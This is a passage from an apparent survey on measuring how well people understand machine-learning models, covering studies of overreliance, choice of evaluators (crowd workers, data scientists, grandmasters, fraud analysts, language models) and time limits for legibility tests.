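The second experiment rules out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the cause. The third suggests that it matters when people see the model. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, so they had already looked at each apartment for themselves. The researchers chose this order after a small trial in which people with the visible two-feature model made first estimates that leaned towards its prediction before they had seen it, apparently because they had learned the model's weights from earlier apartments.

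### Is information overload the reason?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess at the model's output. Participants shown a black-box model wrongly assumed that it would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor. The other is information overload, in which the weights on the screen may distract participants from the apartment.

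The fourth experiment removed the guess, and people with visible weights still corrected less, so anchoring on that guess cannot fully explain the difference. The difference disappeared when people saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. This fits the overload explanation, since the message would restore the attention that the weights had taken away. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also lists poorly designed interfaces among the things that stop overseers from noticing signs of trouble.

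The evidence for overload is indirect, though. The message told people where to look and what to do, so it would probably have helped no matter why they had missed the problem, and nobody measured what participants paid attention to. Overload also implies that eight visible weights should do more harm than two. This was roughly true on the ordinary apartments, where the group with eight visible weights was the worst at simulation and slightly less accurate than the others. But on the three-bathroom apartment, the group with two visible weights had the average estimate closest to the model's. Anchoring may explain that, since this group had guessed the model's price best. The fourth experiment could have separated the two causes, but it used only the two-feature model.

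### How far the result reaches

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, not estate agents or appraisers, and they used one kind of model for one kind of decision. The central comparison in the first two experiments uses a single invented apartment. Because it has no sale price, the researchers could measure how far people's estimates were from the model's, but not how accurate they were. The fourth experiment added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the results showed the same pattern.

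The ordinary apartments are also imperfect examples of cases the model gets right. The model underpriced one of them, a three-bedroom apartment that sold for \$2.53 million, by \$560,000. That error is larger in dollars than the one on the real unusual apartment, though much smaller as a share of the price. A participant who departed from the model on this three-bedroom may have been right, so departures on the ordinary apartments do not reliably measure false alarms.

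More fundamentally, the experiments inferred detection from how far people's estimates departed from the model's. An average correction of \$20,000 could mean that everyone lowered the price by that much, or that 4% of people lowered it by \$500,000 and the rest noticed nothing. People may also notice an error without changing their own answer. In *EduPanel*, experts often disagreed with planted errors but rarely revised their own ratings. Asking people directly whether the output is wrong avoids both problems.

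### Later studies

Research since then has found harm, no effect and benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar harm with written explanations. In an exploratory analysis, people relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came on questions where the AI was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* is stricter, because it controls for people's prior beliefs and defines how much reliance is reasonable given what they know. It also found that interpretable models can cause overreliance, and that the amount varied between models that seem equally interpretable. *Explaining Too Much?* found that people performed worse when they saw one verbose language model's full reasoning than when they saw only its answer.

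Several studies found no clear difference from showing people an explanation or the model itself. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of overriding runs from a 31% fall to a 20% rise, so the study rules out neither a moderate harm nor a small benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy was 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, and the explanation's effect did not depend on whether the AI was right. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that fact-checking explanations that quoted the relevant evidence did not make people accept more wrong verdicts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) is the closest comparison to the apartment experiments,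 since it also showed people either a visible model or a black box. The average error was lower with the visible model (108.75) than with the black box (115.90), but the difference was not significant.

The most encouraging result comes from *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), in which eight professionals marked brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings. When they scored manually first and then used the AI as a check, transparent help improved their performance at finding these events by a median of about 30% over black-box help. Getting help after manual scoring also improved the total count of events, which matters most to doctors, although both transparent help and the later check made scoring take longer. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the third apartment experiment in that seeing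 how the model worked did no harm when people had already formed their own judgement.

What the presentation reveals may matter as much as when people see it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for products and sometimes had information that the algorithm lacked. Telling them which features the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, even though its workings remained hidden. This is consistent with the apartment experiments, where the black-box groups also saw which features the model used and lacked only the weights. People may benefit from knowing what information a model leaves out but gain little from seeing its arithmetic. The form of an explanation matters too. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) found less overreliance with highlighted explanations than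 with written ones, which were harder to take in.

*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarizes a meta-analysis of 89 experiments, which found that transparency mostly improved error rates, speed and trust, but may have increased overreliance when the model was wrong. The apartment result is therefore best read as a real risk of visible models under some conditions, not as a general law.

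### What the choice of test does to the cost

Both apartment models explained 82% of the variation in prices, whether their weights were shown or hidden. Every candidate therefore performed about as well as the others, and the legibility cost would be close to zero under any test that at least one of them passed. But the ranking changed with the test, since the visible two-feature model came first in forward simulation and the black boxes did better on the three-bathroom apartment.

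In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman isolated the effect of presentation more sharply by writing one model in two logically equivalent ways, as alternative sets of conditions and as a points score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers gave the score non-integer weights, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the conditions.

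A cost appears once a more accurate black box joins the candidates. Suppose a neural network explains 88% of the variation in prices, and that people respond to the candidates as follows:

| Candidate | Variation explained | Forward simulation | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, visible weights | 82% | Passes | Fails |
| Linear model, visible weights and warning | 82% | Passes | Passes |
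| Neural network, outputs only | 88% | Fails | Passes |

If the requirement is forward simulation, the cost is 6 percentage points. If it is error detection, the network passes and the cost is zero. If a model has to pass both tests, the cost is 6 points, provided the measurer thought of trying the warning. Otherwise no candidate passes and the cost is undefined, even though the linear model makes the same predictions with or without the warning.

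In the experiment, the researchers knew which apartments were unusual and put warnings only on those. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but that model would miss some and flag some ordinary ones by mistake. A fair test would use the second model's actual warnings, including those on ordinary cases, so that an evaluator who rejects every flagged case produces false alarms.

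## Choosing the evaluators

A doctor, a data scientist and a patient can study the same model and get very different scores on the same test. Changing the evaluators can therefore change which models pass, and so the legibility cost, even though the models stay the same. Three kinds of expertise matter most:

- *Subject-matter expertise* is knowledge of the task, such as lending or medicine. It helps people recognize wrong outputs, but it also lets them score well in forward simulation by guessing the right answer.
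- *Machine-learning expertise* is knowledge of how models learn and go wrong. It helps people read technical explanations and suspect problems in the data.
- *Notation expertise* is fluency in the form in which the model is written, such as a decision tree, an equation or a logical formula.

People often have one kind of expertise without the others. A cardiologist, for example, may know which heart rhythms are dangerous but be unable to read a logical formula. Calling evaluators "experts" therefore tells readers little unless the paper also specifies what they were experts in. Even student volunteers can have relevant experience. In Hong and Roth's study, 22 of the 28 people who predicted a language model's answers used such models regularly, and people who had never used one might have done worse.

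### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model and its curves. The other five examined a model made of many decision trees using SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each output among the features. The exercise contained six common problems. In one, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole data set, as a careless programmer might do to fill in missing values, and this made the predictions jump at that age.

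The participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average, although any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38. Another saw it, admitted not knowing why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated it just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready. Depending on the chart, only 2–6% could accurately explain what its scores meant, and about half didn't understand them at all.

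Experience did help. In an exploratory analysis, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But one participant with four years of experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts, so a tester should measure whether evaluators can read the presentation rather than infer this from their job titles. The survey excluded people with little or no machine-learning experience, who might have done even worse.

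Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. With a pass mark that only the additive model met, the legibility cost would have been zero, because that model was slightly more accurate than the tree-based one (90.7% against 90.4%).

### People who can read the notation

Researchers in formal methods, a branch of computer science, use logic to specify and verify how systems behave. They often describe logical specifications as interpretable because every symbol has an exact meaning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which describes what must happen and when. None had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

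Siu and colleagues ran such a test with signal temporal logic. In this notation, $G_{[0,10]}(x > 2)$ means that $x$ stays above 2 at every moment from 0 to 10, and $F_{[0,10]}(x > 2)$ means that $x$ exceeds 2 at some moment in that period. The 62 participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification that limited what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether every plan allowed by the specification would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

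After practice questions with feedback, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss, which are the most important ones to catch in a safety check.

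Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods and 49 were not. Participants with more familiarity tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.279, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Scores varied widely among the 13, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to their accuracy, although they preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore don't seem to be the main difficulty. Even when the symbols are translated, the reader must still consider every plan that the rules allow. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice in finding violations, as auditors have, may be more useful than practice in writing specifications. The study can't establish how well experienced specialists could do, because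 the familiar group had only 13 people and no participant had prior experience of the game.

### Grandmasters learning from a chess program

Some models may be legible only to people at the top of their field. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. The paper examines whether the program used ideas that human players did not have, and whether people could learn them.

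AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the network's internal activity $z_t^+$ at each step $t$ of the continuation it preferred with its activity $z_t^-$ in a worse one. They then solved

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \;\text{ for every step } t$$

The resulting vector $v$ represents something at least as present throughout the preferred plan as in the worse one. Each vector was a candidate concept and had to pass two filters. The first kept a candidate only if example positions for it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because they did not fit AlphaZero's games better than games between people. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

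The evaluators were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test was a form of forward simulation.

All four improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were so few participants and the improvement could partly reflect easier puzzles or a greater readiness to look for counterintuitive moves. A control group that studied unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations.

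Even the grandmasters found the puzzles very complicated. Ordinary club players would probably have learned much less, and a researcher who tested only them might conclude that nobody could learn the concepts. That conclusion would be wrong if the purpose is to help elite players improve. But the grandmasters' success is not enough if ordinary players have to understand the program's advice.

### Professional fraud analysts

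Experts may also gain little from an explanation because they already know what it shows. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested explanations with three professionals who review online purchases for fraud. In this application-grounded evaluation, the analysts reviewed real transactions and could approve a purchase, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague, as they usually do.

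The analysts reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. In the first, they saw only the transaction details. In another, they also saw the model's fraud score, and in the remaining five they saw the score with six highlighted features. Three of those five conditions each used a different explanation method to select the features, and the last two used random or irrelevant features as placebos. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

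| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and fraud score | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Details, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s |

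The fraud score made the analysts faster, but TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed them down. The times include ten minutes for each case passed to a senior colleague. None of the explanations significantly reduced the lost revenue. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model relied on signals the analysts already used. A beginner might learn more from the same explanation.

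In an earlier trial with the same three analysts, explanations had appeared to improve accuracy. But half of the transactions in that trial were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15% in the later one, and the researchers counted every mistake equally, regardless of the money at stake. A study can therefore choose suitable evaluators and still test them poorly. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so some of the differences in speed may come from practice or from the novelty of the first explanations.

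### Training a program to take the test

Trials with professionals are slow and can compare only a few explanations. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a cheaper first step called SimEvals, in which a machine learning program takes the test:

1. The researcher decides what each participant would see, such as a loan application and the LIME weights for it.
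2. The researcher pairs many such examples with the right answers to the test question. In forward simulation, the right answer is the model's output.
3. A program learns to predict the answers from the examples, and the researcher measures its accuracy on new ones.
4. The researcher repeats this for each explanation method and takes the most promising methods to a study with people.

The program measures how much useful information an explanation contains, without imitating the way people think. Chen and colleagues compared its results with those of Mechanical Turk workers, using 20 workers per explanation method. One task was to predict whether a model's output would rise when one feature increased. The other was to tell whether the training data contained the missing-age error from Kaur and colleagues' study.

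| Explanation | Change in output: program | Change in output: people | Data error: program | Data error: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The same explanations worked best for the program and for people. LIME was best for predicting changes in the output, while SHAP and the additive model were best for finding the data error. In forward simulation, the program also did better with LIME than with Anchor or no explanation, the same order as for Hase and Bansal's participants. But small differences in the program's results did not hold for people. When predicting changes in the output, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse.

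The program also scored 12 to 36 points higher than people. With a pass mark of 80%, LIME would pass on the first task with the program as evaluator but fail with people. A trained program can use information that people would never notice. For example, a SimEval would rate the single-pixel explanations of handwritten digits as excellent.

Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, applied SimEvals to the fraud-detection trial. They trained programs on 1,000 transactions and tested them on 500 that the analysts had reviewed. Like the analysts, the programs did not do significantly better with any of the explanations than with the fraud score alone. This agreement is encouraging but weak, because both studies may have been too small to detect a difference. Without explanations, for instance, the 90% confidence interval for the program's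 lost revenue ran from 4.7% to 12.7%.

The match was poorer for individual decisions. Martin and colleagues paired transactions that analysts had called fraudulent with ones they had not, and checked how often the programs gave the first a higher score. They did so about 68–73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The original fraud score did so 70–73% of the time, so the programs were no better at predicting analysts' decisions.

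### Language models as evaluators

A language model can take a test without any special training. The researcher puts the examples and explanations into a prompt and asks for predictions. *ConSim* (2025) uses this method to compare explanations on a scale that human studies could not reach, but presents the results as an approximation that may justify a later human study.

Language models know enough about many subjects to guess the right answer as a human expert would. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments and found that explanations changed the predictions very little. In one test, the model to be predicted sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence that a biography was not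 a dentist's. The first should be far more useful, but the average score was 71.2% with either.

Hiding the names of the categories prevents direct guessing, but it lets an explanation score well just by revealing what the labels mean, such as that "Class 0" means surgeon. An artificial explanation that did only this beat every real method. Including it in a test shows how much of a score could come from decoding the labels. The study also recommends using several language models, since one of the four it tested showed the opposite pattern from the others.

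Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 language models take adapted versions of five studies with people. They compared the order in which people and models ranked the explanations, because models often get the exact scores wrong. Suppose the average human score for explanation $i$ is $\mu_i$ and a language model's score is off by $\epsilon_i$. If people score higher with $i$ than with $j$, the language model is sure to rank them correctly when

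$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

In one of the human studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels and scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% without either. If a language model overestimated the counterfactual score by 2 points and the causal score by 5, it would wrongly rank causal explanations higher, at 66.4% to 65.6%.

Even if a language model ranks the explanations in the same order as people do, that is not enough to calculate a legibility cost, because whether an explanation passes depends on its score. Suppose the model overestimated all three scores by 5 points and the pass mark was 65%. The order would be correct, but the model would pass two explanations while people would pass none, so the measurer would report a cost when there should be none to report. Before using a language model with a pass mark, the measurer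 would have to check its scores against people's scores on some of the same questions.

The evidence on ranking is mixed. In another of the studies, 70 healthcare professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a model. Twelve of the 14 language models gave rankings that correlated positively with the professionals' results, but the estimates were clearly above zero for only five. This is a lenient test, because half of all possible orders of three explanations correlate positively. Kenny and colleagues had to replace the blood alcohol data with artificial data, since the language models had probably seen the real formula in training. They recommend tests with language models as a complement to studies with people.

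Repeated answers from one language model also don't show how much people differ from one another. If a requirement is that nine in ten users understand a model, an accurate estimate of average understanding doesn't show whether the model meets it. The same caution applies when developers use small language models to verify a larger model's written solutions.

### Intended users or the public

Testing with the intended users fits the purpose of most legibility requirements. If only radiologists will see a model's output, rejecting it because other people cannot read it gives up performance without helping anyone. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that volunteers without the relevant expertise cannot show how experts would use an explanation, and that a fair trial also needs the real task and real data. But professionals are expensive and scarce, so a study may have as few as three participants.

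Lay people are cheaper than experts and easier to recruit in large numbers. Large samples help offset the wide variation among crowd workers that Lage and colleagues found in their pilot. Lay people's lack of subject knowledge can also be useful. Baer and colleagues chose a task in which such knowledge could not help, so participants who did better than chance must have learned something about the classifier.

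Testing with the public also has a political argument behind it. A person who is refused a loan or denied parole may want to challenge the decision, and jurors, journalists and voters may need to judge whether a public body should use the model. If only the model's professional users can understand it, everyone else has to trust them. Requiring that lay people understand the model sets a stricter standard, and meeting it may reduce performance more.

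Suppose a hospital can choose among three models that predict which patients will need intensive care, and the pass mark is 75% on a counterfactual prediction test.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Data scientists | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many trees, explained with SHAP | 91% | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| Additive model with curves | 89% | 84% | 78% | 62% |
| Six rules in plain English | 85% | 88% | 86% | 77% |

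The legibility cost is zero with data scientists as evaluators, 2 percentage points with doctors and 6 with patients. The hospital could reasonably use the additive model if doctors need to understand it at the bedside, but not if the hospital has promised that patients can check their own results. Giving one figure without naming the evaluators would hide the effect of choosing different evaluators.

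Preparation can partly make up for missing expertise, so a test with lay people is not always stricter than one with experts. Only 4 of Kaur and colleagues' 11 data scientists questioned the missing-age error, whereas Chen and colleagues' crowd workers gave the right answer 67.4% of the time with SHAP. The crowd workers' task was easier because they knew what question to answer and had practised on 15 examples with feedback, while the data scientists had to notice the problem for themselves. Data scientists with the same practice might have done better than either group.

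## Setting the time budget

Even a model's intended users may fail a legibility test if they have too little time. Lipton specified only "reasonable" time, so anyone who runs a test has to set a numerical limit. The time budget consists of *learning time* before the test and *answering time* for each question.

### Learning time and answering time

A test measures what people have learned if it hides the explanation while they answer, as Baer and colleagues did with their highlighted curves. If the explanation stays on the screen, people can score well by reading it carefully each time, even if they remember nothing. More learning time mainly helps when the explanation is hidden, and more answering time mainly helps when it stays visible.

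The realistic amount of learning time depends on how often someone will use the model. Suppose a nurse can train for 20 minutes and then check each output in 18 seconds, or train for 2 minutes and take 45 seconds per output. The longer training takes 18 extra minutes and saves 27 seconds per output, so the nurse recovers the extra time after 40 outputs. A nurse may check that many within days, but a patient may see only one, so a test for patients should allow very little learning time.

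### Time limits and recorded times

A hard limit ends the question when time runs out, so it measures what people can do by a deadline. Recorded response times measure how long people choose to take. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) combined elements of both, with a timer that suggested 60 seconds per question and turned red at zero but let people keep working.

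A time limit much longer than people need has almost no effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants had 60 seconds per round to judge an image with the help of an AI recommendation. The median times were 4 seconds for the first judgement and 7 seconds for the revised one, and only 68 of 60,320 rounds reached the limit. The experiment therefore measured accuracy when people could take as long as they wanted.

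Recorded times depend on when the clock starts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations appeared word by word and the clock started only once they were complete, so the recorded times left out any earlier reading. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) compared an augmented-reality view with a flat map. People took longer with the augmented-reality view, but without AI help, the difference was no longer significant after the researchers subtracted the time spent searching for options.

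A short response time can also mean that people saw no reason to look closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. The second decision took about 54% as long when the AI agreed with the first. A long response time doesn't guarantee a better answer either. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people who took longer to work out an AI agent's goal were not significantly more accurate. Some long response times include time away from the task. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports extreme values from online participants who disconnected, did something else and came back. A median is less sensitive to such values than a mean.

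### How people trade speed for accuracy

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. CoXAM, Rawshan and colleagues' computer model of how people use explanations, represents this with a standard theory from psychology in which a person collects noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The probability of a correct answer $P$ and the expected decision time $T$ are approximately

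$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ag/\nu^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{g}\tanh\!\left(\frac{ag}{\nu^2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the strength of the evidence, $\nu$ is the noise and $a$ is the amount of evidence the person requires. With $g = 0.5$ and $\nu = 1$, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 increases accuracy from 73% to 88% and the time from 0.9 to 3.0 units. Doubling $a$ again adds only 10 percentage points and takes another 4.7 units. Extra time therefore helps most when people have very little of it.

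CoXAM also chooses between ways of reasoning by subtracting a penalty for time from the chance of being right:

$$V = P - \gamma T$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much accuracy the person would give up to save a second, and $T$ now includes reading and mental arithmetic. This trade-off is why CoXAM mostly followed the tree for the hybrid group, which saw both forms. On the wine data, using the weights was slightly more accurate than using the tree, but took an expected 11.1 seconds instead of 9.1. If the difference in accuracy were 1 percentage point, anyone who valued a second at more than half a point would choose the tree. These times are rough, because CoXAM assumes 1 second for each item read and 2 seconds for each calculation.

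*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) combines speed and accuracy into a single score by dividing the mutual information between people's answers and the model's outputs by the average response time. Suppose a model gives two outputs equally often and people mispredict both equally often. People who are right 90% of the time and take 10 seconds transfer 0.053 bits per second, while people who are right 70% of the time and take 2 seconds transfer 0.059 bits per second. The second group scores higher but would fail a pass mark of 80%, so this score can't replace separate figures for accuracy and time.

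### A worked example

In this invented example, a lender can use a decision tree of depth 6 that is 86% accurate or a set of 12 rules that is 88% accurate. Each rule has three conditions, and checking one condition takes 3 seconds. The tree requires at most 6 checks, or 18 seconds. With the rule set, a person has to check all 36 conditions, which takes 108 seconds.

With a 45-second limit, which researchers have also set for people checking a language model's mathematics, only the tree counts as human-understandable, and the legibility cost is 2 percentage points. With the same models and evaluators but a 120-second limit, both models count and the cost falls to zero.

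The figure of 3 seconds per condition would need testing, because new concepts slowed people down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. A rule set calculated to fit within the limit at that rate might exceed it if its conditions use unfamiliar terms.

### Explanations under time pressure

Time pressure may also change which explanation works best. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, tested this first on simulated users and then on people. Their explanations gave each feature a weight and came in four kinds:

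- *Faithful* explanations matched the model's behaviour as closely as possible.
- *Sparse* explanations had only two non-zero weights.
- *Robust* explanations used the same weights for every input.
- *Sparse and robust* explanations used the same two non-zero weights for every input.

The simulated users were small decision trees trained on ten examples. For forward simulation, one version multiplied every feature by its weight and added the results, while a version with limited mental capacity used only the two largest weights. The first did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, and the second did best with sparse ones.

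In the study with people, participants diagnosed imaginary aliens from measurements such as antenna length. The researchers recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of 10 for each combination of task and explanation. Participants studied ten examples, then answered 30 questions with the explanation in view. To imitate limited mental capacity, the researchers showed some participants a countdown of about seven minutes for the whole test and a suggested time for each question, which was about 13 seconds in their example screen. The timers ran only during the test, so they did not restrict learning time.

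The results from human participants only partly support the prediction about time pressure. Across all participants in the timed test, no type of explanation was significantly better than any other. Nofshin and colleagues report that sparse explanations beat faithful ones under time pressure. But this result seems to come from the better-scoring half of each group, about five people per explanation, so we can infer little from it about what an average user can do in a hurry.

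The model used for forward simulation also favoured sparse explanations. It based each diagnosis on one of two measurements, so two weights were enough to describe it. The researchers had to add unnecessary weights to the faithful explanations to make the two kinds differ. People who saw the sparse explanations had less arithmetic to do, and they lost no information, because the sparse explanations disagreed with the model on 4% of inputs and the faithful ones on 7%. Most real models depend on more features, so cutting an explanation to two weights would make it less accurate.

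Other explanations did better on the other two tasks, which had no timer. When people had to detect whether a doctor had used a forbidden measurement, faithful explanations were significantly better than all three alternatives. When they had to predict whether a change in one measurement would raise or lower a risk score, robust explanations did best in the simulation, but among all participants they were significantly better only than sparse ones. Some people given robust explanations ignored them and worked out the pattern from the examples.

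Seven of the 17 differences the simulation predicted were significant among all participants, and none was reversed. The researchers had chosen a third of the test questions because the simulated users got them right with the predicted best explanation, which probably helped the predictions. Many people scored close to 30 or close to 15, the score expected from guessing. With groups this small, one or two people who worked out the method could change a group's average considerably.

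### Catching mistakes in a hurry

Time pressure can also make people more likely to accept a wrong output. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

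The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, for people who kept their original estimate, to 1, for people who adopted the AI's. Someone who moved from 30% to 40% after seeing the AI's estimate of 50% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a small but significant increase.

The countdown did not make professionals accept harmful advice more often. In 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, their own judgment was on the correct side of a clinical threshold before they followed the AI to the wrong side. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

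Swaroop and colleagues found a larger effect with logic puzzles about medicines for aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants earned half a point for choosing the second-best medicine. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, while others had to answer first and could then change their answer.

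| What people saw | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| No advice | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Advice after own answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, average scores with advice fell by only 3 points, but people who saw the advice before answering followed significantly more bad recommendations. Most of the AI's advice was good, so relying on it more did little harm to the average. If the pass mark required people to avoid at least half of the bad recommendations, showing the advice first would pass without a timer (59% avoided) and fail with one (41%). Showing it after people had answered would pass with or without a timer. A pass mark based only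 on the average score might not detect this difference.

Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *Offloading Score* (2026) takes the link between time pressure and reliance as established and uses it to validate a new measure of reliance, comparing people who had one hour for a programming task with people who had four. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time to decide. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when more depended on the decision, but they also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. So a model that passes an error detection test at 30 seconds may not pass at 60.

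### Choosing and reporting the limit

The time limit should be based on the time people will have in real use. Suppose a clerk handles 80 applications in a seven-hour day, or one every 315 seconds. If reading the documents and recording the decision take 240 seconds, 75 seconds remain for understanding the model's output, which is enough in the worked example for the tree but not for the rule set. On a day with 100 applications, only 12 seconds remain and neither model is usable. A limit based on the average day would miss this problem, so the measurer should also test with the time available on busy days.

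Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in clinics usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown on each one. A more realistic test would give people a set of cases and a total time limit, and let them decide how long to spend on each.

Reporting scores at several time limits lets readers find the one closest to their own situation. The table extends the worked example by letting response times vary normally, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds for the tree and 20 seconds for the rule set. It assumes that people who finish are always right and that those who run out of time guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

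| Limit | Score with the tree | Score with the rule set | Cost, pass mark 80% | Cost, pass mark 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 61% | 50% | Undefined | Undefined |
| 45 s | 100% | 50% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 120 s | 100% | 86% | 0 | 2 points |
| 150 s | 100% | 99% | 0 | 0 |

At 120 seconds, the average person can finish the rule set, but about 27% of attempts still run out of time. The measured cost therefore depends on the pass mark and on how unfinished answers are counted. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* left them out, which hardly mattered because they made up only 0.11% of rounds. Leaving them out here would raise the rule set's score from 86% to 100%, enough to pass even the stricter mark.

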